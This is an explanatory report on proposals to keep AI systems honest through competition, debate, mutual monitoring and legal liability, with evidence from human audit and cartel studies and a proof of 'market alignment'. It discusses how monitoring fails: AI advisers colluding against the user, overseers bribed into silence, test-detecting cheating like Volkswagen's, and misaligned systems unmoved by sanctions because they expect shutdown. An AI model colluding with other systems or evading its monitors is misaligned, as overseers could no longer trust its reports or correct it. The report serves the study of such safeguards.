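# Whether competition and monitoring can keep advanced AI systems aligned with human goals

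## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their users and developers intend. Most work on it deals with one system at a time. Developers train a model, people or other models grade its answers, and the developers adjust it until the grades are good enough. A smaller group of researchers, with forerunners in the 1980s, considers the possibility that this method never becomes fully reliable. They look for ways to get honest service from a group of AI systems, none of them trustworthy alone, by having them compete for users, criticise each other's work and report each other's misconduct. The idea is based on human society, where customers leave bad suppliers and auditors check the books, without anyone first having to make the supplier or the bookkeeper a good person.

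The case for relying on competition and monitoring begins with the weakness of relying on alignment alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) write that no one today knows how to reliably make AI systems seek the goals humans want. The engineer Eric Drexler adds that even a method that worked would not be enough, because careless or malicious people may use AI to build something harmful. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) still calls progress on alignment extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful, but he denies that safety has to wait for it.

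What changes is how much has to be true of each system. The position appears in its starkest form in *Institutional AI* (2026): agents may keep any internal goals at all, a preference for deception included, so long as monitoring and penalties make misconduct unprofitable on average. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) compares current training methods to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where every transaction needs a policeman. The alternative is a city whose rules make cooperation cheaper than conflict. (That paper would put the rules inside a single AI system, among its competing components. Most of the other proposals put them between systems.)

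In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should choose their future robots the way they would choose a country to emigrate to. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place where her skills were valued, she could buy good things cheaply and robbery was kept in check. She would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks it matters more that humans and robots have a law they both accept than that they agree on the right values.

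### A doctor and her advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks AI systems which drug to prescribe. Each system favours the better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours the products of the company that built or sponsored it. In the version used here, there are two such advisers, and the hospital runs a third system to check their advice.

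The doctor is the principal, the party on whose behalf the others act. In larger cases, the principal is the public. The advisers are agents, meaning people, firms or AI systems that act for someone else. They are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from hers, though here only partly. The hospital's system is an overseer, which checks the agents' conduct and can report or sanction it. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent after finding misconduct, such as the loss of the hospital's contract.

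A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes what a party wants. Using one to describe an AI system does not imply that the system has desires in the human sense. Suppose that for one patient drug A would do 60 points of good and drug B 80, and that the doctor cares about nothing else. Adviser A adds 30 points to its sponsor's product, so it scores drug A at 90 and drug B at 80 and prefers the worse drug. Adviser B adds 30 points to drug B, so it scores them at 60 and 110. The average scores are 75 and 95, which are the doctor's own scores with 15 points added to each drug, so the biases cancel. The doctor cannot simply take that average, because she does not see the advisers' utility functions. She sees only what they choose to tell her, and each adviser's best choice depends on what the other does.

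Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way. Its central concept here is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a buyer chooses whether to pay and a seller chooses whether to deliver. Each gets 3 if both do so and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that party gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each party does better by withholding, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so rational parties both withhold and get 1 each.

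If a court enforces the bargain, a party that cheats has to pay damages, so a one-sided breach leaves each party with 2. Performing is now the better choice whether the other party performs (3 against 2) or breaches (2 against 1). Both parties still want what they wanted before, but each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Advocates of the proposal hope to do the same with the doctor's advisers, by arranging her choices and the hospital's checks so that candid advice is the equilibrium.

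The obvious risk is collusion, which is cooperation among agents, or between an agent and its overseer, against the interest of the principal. The two advisers might divide the market, with adviser A not challenging B's heart drugs and B not challenging A's painkillers. Or the hospital's system might let slanted advice through. The doctor would then see agreement and clean reports, and would have no reason to suspect either.

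### Four forms of the proposal

In the version Collina and colleagues study, the pressure comes from the user's freedom to choose. Each AI provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company does when it releases a fixed model. The doctor knows how the models behave and decides how to use them. She may consult them all before each decision, or test them first and then sign up with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues compare her results with what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned adviser. They mostly treat the companies as the strategic players, but note that AI systems that train other AI systems could take the companies' place.

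Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed argument before a judge in 2018 under the name "debate". Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a less capable judge decides. In the hospital, the two advisers would dispute the prescription in front of the doctor, and each would gain only by winning. The hope, as Collina and colleagues summarise it, is that honesty wins because refuting a lie is easier than telling one that holds up. The doctor does not need to find the flaw in adviser A's case if adviser B has a strong incentive to point it out.

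Mutual monitoring is mainly Drexler's proposal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictures advanced AI as a range of services that perform particular tasks, with AI systems of comparable ability watching plans and actions for signs of trouble. His 2025 essay divides a large undertaking into roles. Competing models draft and criticise plans, and humans choose among them with the help of AI advisers that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry out the work in steps, while other systems track budgets, milestones and compliance and report to people. Under this scheme, the whole can reach superhuman ability without requiring people to trust any single superhuman system. *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a WIRED article by the science fiction writer David Brin, proposes a more combative version in which AI systems with registered identities earn memory or processing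 power by reporting each other's misdeeds.

The fourth form is a legal order in which AI systems trade and bear liability. Hanson's post outlines it, and Salib and Goldstein develop it as law. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already do. An AI system might then supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to avoid conflict. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems must have these rights before the law can impose enforceable duties on them directly. For example, an AI adviser that owned its fees could use them to pay damages for bad advice.

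### Where the idea came from

An undated post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, names the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) as the earliest influential statement its writer could think of. Drexler says that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea that engineers could get trustworthy answers from diverse, untrustworthy AI systems by building checks and balances among them. Drexler set it out in his 2019 report and has since expressed regret for any confusion the delay caused.

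Brin calls the proposal "reciprocal accountability". He starts from the claim that people are bad at noticing their own delusions, that no private discipline has ever cured them of this, and that critics and rivals are better at noticing them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he finds the method at work in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, and likens it to the checks and balances of the American constitution. He advises anyone who fears that one AI system will grow too clever to give it rivals that are just as smart and have an interest in stopping it.

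The Foresight Institute post also records an early objection from Michael Anissimov, who told Brin that humans care about belonging to a society because they evolved in groups, and that an AI system without that history might be indifferent to the invitation. The post's writer accepted the point about motives but replied that nobody was counting on gratitude, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would be so great that a rational system would have no other choice. This answer bases the proposal on the payoffs AI systems face rather than on their character, as do later versions such as *Institutional AI*.

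The idea appeared in OpenAI's founding statements in December 2015. The company's website called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* reproduces an exchange in which the journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil", and Sam Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. In the fuller quotation in Elektor Magazine, Altman expected "many, many AIs" to keep the few malicious ones in check, and thought this likelier than a single AI dwarfing everything else. Altman's many AIs are tools of mostly decent people, whereas Drexler's argument is bolder because he allows that every system in the group may be untrustworthy.

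The most recent restatement, from the social sciences, is Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026). Törnberg argues that aligning individual models will not be enough once AI agents interact in lasting populations, because the rules for their interactions also shape what they do together. He draws on research into how communities sustain cooperation and how scientists correct each other. He does not assume that these findings carry over to AI, and proposes experiments that place matched populations of AI agents under different rules.

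### Six assumptions

The four forms rest on much the same assumptions, but to different degrees. Competition for the doctor's choice depends most on biases that offset each other, while debate depends most on a judge who can tell a sound rebuttal from a merely persuasive one. Monitoring fails if the monitors side with those they monitor, and a legal order works only if its members have something to lose.

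1. The systems' goals differ in ways that offset each other. In the doctor's case the biases cancel because each drug has one manufacturer and each manufacturer has an adviser in the market. Suppose there is also a drug C, worth 90 points to the patient, with no adviser to favour it. The average of the two rankings is then 90 for drug C and 95 for drug B, and the best drug loses. Collina and colleagues describe another route to offsetting goals, which needs no commercial rivalry. If developers aim every model at the user's goals and miss at random, the misses of many models will tend to surround the target. That requires the misses to fall on different sides of it.

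2. The systems do not collude. Drexler thinks engineers can secure this by design, for instance by using many diverse systems and limiting communication between them.

3. Overseers can recognise misconduct. The doctor, or someone acting for her, has to be able to tell slanted advice from an honest mistake or an unwelcome truth. Brin expects that humans will soon be too slow for such work, and in his WIRED essay he hands it to AI systems on the ground that only they will be quick enough to catch each other. Someone must still be able to judge whether an accusation by one AI system against another is true.

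4. Sanctions matter to the system. A lost contract deters only an agent that values the contract and adjusts its conduct to keep it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a misaligned AI system which already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it has little more to fear from punishment. This is part of their reason for giving AI systems property and trading partners first.

5. No system can overpower the rest. Rivals restrain an agent only while they are strong enough, singly or together, to stop it. Brin's WIRED essay accordingly calls for AI individuals of "relatively equal competitive strength". Altman's answer to Levy has the same premise, in the form of a forecast: he thought "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else" the less likely future.

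6. Humans keep the power to choose and to punish. The doctor must be free to ignore both advisers, and the hospital must be able to replace the system that checks them. Drexler reserves the choice of plans for people, and Törnberg holds that humans must retain authority over collective purposes and constraints, and that those who exercise it must answer to the people it affects. Others settle for less. Brin suggests that humans could keep some leverage as allies whose support tips the balance between AI rivals. Hanson looks ahead to robots vastly more capable than people, and compares humans at that stage to retirees in a foreign country, with few skills to sell and savings to live on. Their comfort would depend on the robots' respect for human property, which he thinks could last if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

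## Evidence from human institutions: when monitoring and competition restrain people

Governments and companies have always had to get honest work out of people they could not fully trust, and economists have measured how well some of their methods succeed. Four especially informative field studies cover village roads in Indonesia, factory pollution in India, car exhaust tests in New York and price-fixing in the United States. A simple model of why agents comply makes the results easier to follow.

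### When the threat of punishment deters

Suppose an agent can cheat for a gain of g. If nobody catches the agent, it keeps the gain. If somebody does, which happens with probability p, it loses the gain and pays a sanction of F. Cheating then brings in (1 − p)g − pF on average, and honesty brings in nothing. An agent that cares only about the average outcome complies when cheating does not pay, which is when

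p ≥ g / (g + F).

A clerk who could steal 10 and would pay a penalty of 90 if caught stays honest when the probability of detection is at least 0.1. With a penalty of only 10, the probability must be at least 0.5. If the clerk could steal 1,000 and the penalty were still 10, it would have to be about 0.99. Monitoring that deters small thefts may therefore fail to deter large ones.

An agent with little to lose can be as hard to deter as one with much to gain. A fine of 90 does little to deter someone who owns 10 and is about to leave the country, so F has to measure what the agent would actually lose rather than the legal penalty. The formula also assumes that an agent caught cheating forfeits the gain. If the agent can keep the gain, it complies only when p is at least g/F, so when g is larger than F, even certain detection is not enough.

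Raising p, the chance that fraud is penalized, takes more than sending out more inspectors. Inspectors also have to notice the fraud and be able to prove it, and someone has to impose the penalty. If inspectors visit half of all sites, can prove half of the fraud there, and half of the proven cases lead to a penalty, p is one-eighth. The penalty would then have to be at least seven times the gain to deter fraud.

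### Two ways monitoring goes wrong

The model assumes that the overseer checks everything that matters and reports what it finds. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed what happens when the overseer can measure only part of the agent's work. A teacher, for example, might divide the week between arithmetic, which an exam tests, and discussion, which no exam tests. If the school starts paying for exam results, an hour of arithmetic earns the teacher more but an hour of discussion doesn't, so the teacher moves hours to arithmetic. The children's scores go up, but they may learn less overall. If the unmeasured part of the job is important enough, the school does better to pay a flat wage. Misconduct can shift in the same way, because checking for one kind of fraud makes the unchecked kinds more attractive.

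Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested and make it run differently. Laboratory results for those cars therefore revealed little about their emissions on the road.

In 1986, Jean Tirole analysed the other failure, collusion between the overseer and the agent. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. In the clerk's case, with g at 10 and F at 90, the clerk ends up with 10 if the supervisor is silent and −90 if the supervisor reports, so the clerk would pay up to 100 for silence. Heavier penalties make collusion harder to prevent. If F rises to 990, the required probability of detection falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the largest bribe worth paying rises from 100 to 1,000.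 The principal then has to offer the supervisor more than that for an honest report, or find someone to check the supervisor.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

More audits might not reduce theft in a country with widespread corruption, because auditors can take bribes too. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether they would in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. The typical village received about $8,800, more than its government usually spent in a year. Each project normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In randomly selected subdistricts, officials learned before building began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

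To measure theft, Olken's team compared what each village claimed to have spent on its road with the team's own estimate of the cost. Engineers dug ten core samples per road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to see how much material is lost in construction when nobody steals any.

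In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 per cent of the money was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. The estimate is not very precise. In one version of the analysis, the fall for the roads alone is only 4.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so it was apparently the prospect of an audit that made officials steal less.

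Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when officials knew that the auditors were coming. Olken argues that this was because punishment was far from certain even when an audit was guaranteed. The auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and there was almost never enough evidence for a prosecution. Village heads had more to fear from the voters. Where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6 per cent.

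The audits also seem to have shifted some of the corruption into hiring for the road work, which the auditors did not check. About 30 per cent of surveyed households had someone in a paid job on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have such a job in audited villages than in the others. Olken thinks officials were probably making up for lost income by favouring their families, as the theory of partial measurement would predict. He admits that an official under scrutiny might also hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard.

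Even so, the audits were worth their cost. Each one cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468, not counting the benefit of a longer-lasting road. Olken cautions that the study covered only one round of audits. Auditors who return every year might get to know the officials well enough to take bribes, so he suggests rotating them.

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor officials. Officials had to account for the money at public meetings, but Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In some villages, the researchers gave out 300 or 500 invitations themselves. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount missing barely changed.

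The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but not the theft of materials. A labourer who speaks up at a meeting may get his own wages back, whereas everyone in the village benefits when someone exposes a theft of gravel, so each villager can leave it to the others. The difference was not due to villagers knowing more about the wages, since if anything they seemed to know more about the missing materials.

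In a third group of villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed out the forms, but there was no reduction when neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out. The heads apparently gave the forms to people likely to be kind, since the comments in those villages were more favourable even though more money was missing.

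A later re-analysis, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, is more favourable to monitoring by villagers. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to watch officials when a credible auditor is already doing so. The comparison calls for some caution because it relies on smaller groups than Olken's overall averages. If it is right, a second layer of monitoring can add much less than it would achieve alone.

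### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The neighbourhood heads could choose who would comment on the projects. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had similar control over their pollution auditors. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit, with three visits and laboratory tests, would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Under the scheme's rules, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But the regulator distrusted the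 reports so much that it hardly used them, and the plants once went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that nobody followed up on the reports.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'.

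The engineers made similar checks at some of the plants still under the old system and found that the auditors' reports had been very unreliable. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

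Under the new system, this kind of false report became about 80 per cent less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. So the improvement cannot have come just from more honest firms signing up. Some cheating continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings at the same plants.

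Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

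The deterrence model explains this pattern well. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant that broke the law, but only the worst offenders were likely to face a large penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

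The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that most would have been weak alone. Auditors could have pocketed higher fees without doing more work, and checks by engineers would have been less effective if auditors could still win customers by being lenient. Evidence from Buenos Aires gives this some support. Duflo and colleagues note that Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing there only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In the model, higher pay gives an official more to lose, which deters corruption only if it might be discovered.

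The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Afterwards, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, helped to pay for the study.)

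### Competition among exhaust testers

Gujarat's auditors competed for the plants' business, and a reputation for leniency helped them win it. The Gujarat experiment did not vary the number of competitors, but that number varied a great deal in the market studied in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). The paper analysed 28,001,355 exhaust tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State, most of them garages that also repair cars. The state requires the test, but the driver chooses the garage. A driver whose car passes is likely to return for repairs and servicing, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year to the garage. The garage is therefore in the position of Tirole's supervisor, with the driver's future business as the bribe.

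Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount than the one before. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had few regular customers and a poor chance of survival, than at established ones. The effect was smaller at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

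The study by Bennett and colleagues is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because garages were not assigned to neighbourhoods at random and the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without retesting the cars. Places with many garages might have had higher pass rates because their cars were cleaner. The researchers consider this very unlikely. Their best evidence is that competition increased leniency more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate, which a difference in how clean the cars were would not readily explain. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could falsify by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars had a computerised test that read faults from the car's own systems.

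Bennett and colleagues also point out that the price of the test was fixed. Garages could not attract drivers with a discount, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. Competition might do less harm where firms can cut prices, but Gujarat's auditors could cut theirs, and the result was cheap audits with invented readings.

Similar effects appear in other markets. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for these ratings and want them to be high. Kellogg Insight reports on mathematical models, built with real emissions data, that link fierce competition among carmakers to more emissions cheating. That work is about the carmakers being inspected rather than the inspectors, and it relies more on modelling than the New York study does.

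### Rewards for the first to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high instead of competing. The authorities may know nothing about the agreement, so leniency programmes try to get information from the members by sparing the first firm that confesses.

The arithmetic resembles that of the deterrence model. Suppose that two firms each gain 10 from a secret agreement and would each pay a fine of 90 if it came to light. The authorities never discover anything without help. A firm that confesses first gives up its gain and pays no fine. A firm that keeps quiet gains 10 if its partner also keeps quiet and loses 90 if the partner confesses. If q is the probability that the partner confesses, silence pays only when 10(1 − q) is greater than 90q, which means that q has to be below 0.1. This is the same threshold as before, but now each firm is afraid of its partner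 instead of an inspector. (Firms that expect to profit together for years have more reason to trust each other than this single round suggests.)

An experiment summarized on the Competition Policy International website supports this reasoning. When the first participant to report a cartel received immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if there was no chance of outside detection. The researchers attributed this to distrust among the partners. Without immunity, the probability of detection mattered more.

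Real markets are harder to study because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. A rise in discoveries could mean that the authorities have become better at detection or that there are more cartels to find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by modelling how cartels form and break up. If a leniency programme helps detection, discoveries should jump when it starts. If it also deters firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later settle below their old level. Miller compared these predictions with all the cartel charges brought in the United States over a 20-year period that included a major revision of the country's leniency programme in 1993. The results were consistent with improvements in both detection and deterrence. However, they come from one country, and other changes in the same years could have produced a similar pattern.

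Evidence from Europe is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner, in a study also published in 2009, did not find that the European Commission's first leniency programme, which began in 1996, had made collusion more difficult. (The Commission revised the programme in 2002, near the end of the period he studied.)

The European trucks cartel shows that leniency can expose collusion but may take years to do so. In July 2016 the Commission found that MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF had colluded for 14 years, from 1997 to 2011, including on their list prices. MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission fined the other four a total of about €2.9 billion. MAN's account gave the Commission the sort of inside evidence that Olken's auditors nearly always lacked. But the Commission had been offering leniency since before the cartel began, and the truck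 makers still trusted each other for more than a decade.

Firms often confess only when they are already at risk of being caught. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of American leniency applications arrived after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. Leniency therefore seems to supplement ordinary detection more than replace it.

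Larger fines may not always help. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) point out that offenders who face harsher punishment have a reason to spend more on hiding their offences. In their model, a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers by more without preventing the cartel from forming, but only where a leniency programme is in force.

### Whose favour the overseer needs

Whether monitoring worked depended largely on who could reward or dismiss the overseer. Gujarat's plants could replace a strict auditor and New York's drivers could avoid a strict garage, and competition made this easier by giving them more alternatives. The auditors in Java worked for the central government, and the villages could not replace them. Their independence helped, but without a serious penalty, a fifth of the money still went missing. Gujarat had the opposite problem before the reform. Its regulator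 was willing to cut off a factory's electricity but could not tell from the auditors' reports which factories deserved it.

Competition works better when the customer is also the person who needs protection. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock, which is good for their shoppers (other studies found the opposite among factories and some retailers). With exhaust tests, drivers choose the garage, but the test is supposed to protect everyone who breathes the air.

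Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because some agencies are paid by the companies they rate and others by investors. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The Gujarat experiment also shows that competition among overseers can be made to serve the public. The accuracy bonus made auditors compete to match the engineers' measurements, and the plants had no say in the ranking. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that these auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while those reported under the old system did not. The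 timing of the bonus was not random, so it may not explain the whole increase.

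## Mathematical results: when competition among misaligned advisers serves the user

A doctor choosing between AI advisers wants an honest answer, unlike a driver choosing an exhaust tester, so competition is more likely to help her. Collina and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a group of misaligned advisers in equilibrium leaves her nearly as well off as a single perfectly aligned adviser would. Their paper, which appeared in September 2025 and was revised in February 2026, builds on economists' work on how interested parties persuade decision-makers.

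### One adviser or several

A misaligned adviser can help a doctor very little, even if she knows exactly how it chooses what to tell her. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009). The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation. The doctor knows the rule, hears the message and then does whatever is best for her.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients need a certain drug and the doctor cannot tell which ones. Without advice she prescribes it to nobody and is right 70 per cent of the time. An adviser that knows everything about the patients, but wants as many prescriptions as possible, can recommend the drug for every patient who needs it and for an equal number who don't. A recommended patient then has a 50 per cent chance of needing the drug, so the doctor loses nothing by following the recommendation. She now prescribes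 the drug to 60 per cent of her patients and is still right 70 per cent of the time, so she has gained nothing from the adviser's knowledge.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to any number of yes-or-no questions. The user's goal is to get as many answers right as possible, and the adviser's goal is to have her answer yes as often as possible. They prove that she gets at most one and a half times as many right as she would without advice, even if the adviser chooses the rule that is best for her whenever several serve its own goal equally well. If the questions are unrelated, she gains nothing, as with the drug. In one case with six related questions, she does about 26 per cent better than without advice.

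Lawyers have long believed that adding a second adviser helps. Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides for a talk, *Competition in persuasion*, list media ownership rules, First Amendment law and adversarial trials as examples. Economic theory only partly supports this belief. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who supply evidence that the decision-maker can verify. Competition may be unnecessary if she is sophisticated and knows what the advisers want, because she can treat silence as a bad sign. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough unless the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

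Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition among advisers can either increase or reduce the information they reveal. They also identified the condition under which competing advisers, whatever their goals, never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each adviser must be able to add, on its own, any information the others have left out.

Other results are more favourable. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), Pak Hung Au and Keiichi Kawai modelled sellers who disclose information about the quality of their own proposals. Each seller discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and discloses everything when there are infinitely many. Wu and Ye (2021), in an experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender.

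Some earlier models derived full disclosure from strong assumptions about the advisers. According to Collina and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Ronen Gradwohl and others assumed that each adviser had some chance of being perfectly aligned with the user. Collina and colleagues wanted a result for a market in which no adviser is perfectly aligned.

### How the game works

The players are the doctor and several AI providers. The game has five steps.

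1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines what its model will say after any possible exchange.
2. The doctor learns what all the rules are and decides how to question the models. For example, she could ask them all the same thing, or show one model's answer to the others and ask for criticism.
3. A case comes up. The doctor knows some facts about it, such as what she noticed when examining the patient, and the models know others, such as patterns in medical data. Nobody directly observes how the patient would respond to each drug, which is the "state of the world" in this example.
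4. The doctor talks to each model separately for a fixed number of rounds.
5. She works out what the conversations imply and chooses the action that is best for her on average.

Everyone's payoff depends only on the action she takes and the state of the world, so a provider gets nothing extra for being the one she listened to. If she prescribes drug A, its maker benefits equally whichever model persuaded her.

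The providers choose their rules knowing how the user will respond, so they are playing a game against each other. Collina and colleagues compare how well she does in the game's Nash equilibria with how well she would do with a single perfectly aligned adviser. The result covers every equilibrium, including the worst one for her.

### Market alignment

The condition that makes this work is market alignment, which says that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions comes close to the user's. To state it exactly, write u(a, y) for the doctor's utility when she takes action a and the state is y, and Ui(a, y) for the utility of adviser i. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The market is aligned with error ε if there are weights w1 to wk, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

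| w1U1(a, y) + … + wkUk(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and every state.

The formula includes the constant c, called the offset, because adding the same amount to every outcome's score doesn't change anyone's preferences. An adviser that scores every outcome 0.2 too high still ranks the drugs correctly. The doctor doesn't need to know the weights or the offset, as long as they exist.

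Market alignment can also be described geometrically. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle, including the inside. A utility function can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each outcome. Market alignment means that the user's point, after a shift by the same amount in every coordinate, lies in or near the convex hull of the advisers' points. New advisers can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the market grows.

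The two drug advisers from the original example meet it exactly. With a weight of one-half each, their average scores for drugs A and B are 75 and 95. An offset of −15 turns these into 60 and 80, the doctor's own scores, so ε is 0. (The points could be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing anything.)

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

Suppose the advisers' rules lead the doctor to prescribe drug A, worth 60 points to the patient. Either adviser could switch to a candid rule, and she would then prescribe drug B, worth 80. The switch would lower adviser A's score from 90 to 80 and raise adviser B's from 60 to 110. The average change is a gain of 20, the same as the doctor's. So if candour would help her, it must also help at least one adviser, and that adviser has a reason to switch. The situation with drug A was therefore not an equilibrium.

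The general proof follows the same steps. Let V be the doctor's average utility in some equilibrium and V* what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. For each adviser, then,

average Ui after the switch ≤ average Ui in equilibrium.

Multiply each of these inequalities by the adviser's weight and add them up. By market alignment, the weighted sum of the advisers' utilities is always within ε of u − c. After the switch the doctor gets at least V*, because she can ignore everyone except the candid adviser, so the left side is at least V* − c − ε. The right side is at most V − c + ε. The offset cancels, which leaves

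V ≥ V* − 2ε.

The error counts twice because the weighted average can be wrong by ε about each of the two situations, in opposite directions.

Adding the inequalities requires that the doctor would act the same way whichever adviser made the switch. This holds if a candid adviser can always tell her enough to identify her best action, since she then takes that action no matter who informed her. If the conversation is too short for that, she would have to combine what the candid adviser told her with hints from the others. Her action might then depend on which adviser had switched, because the hints would.

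The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores 2 when a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 when an innocent one is convicted and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer scores 2 when an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 when a guilty one is acquitted and 0 for any conviction. The market is perfectly aligned because the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's scores add up to the judge's.

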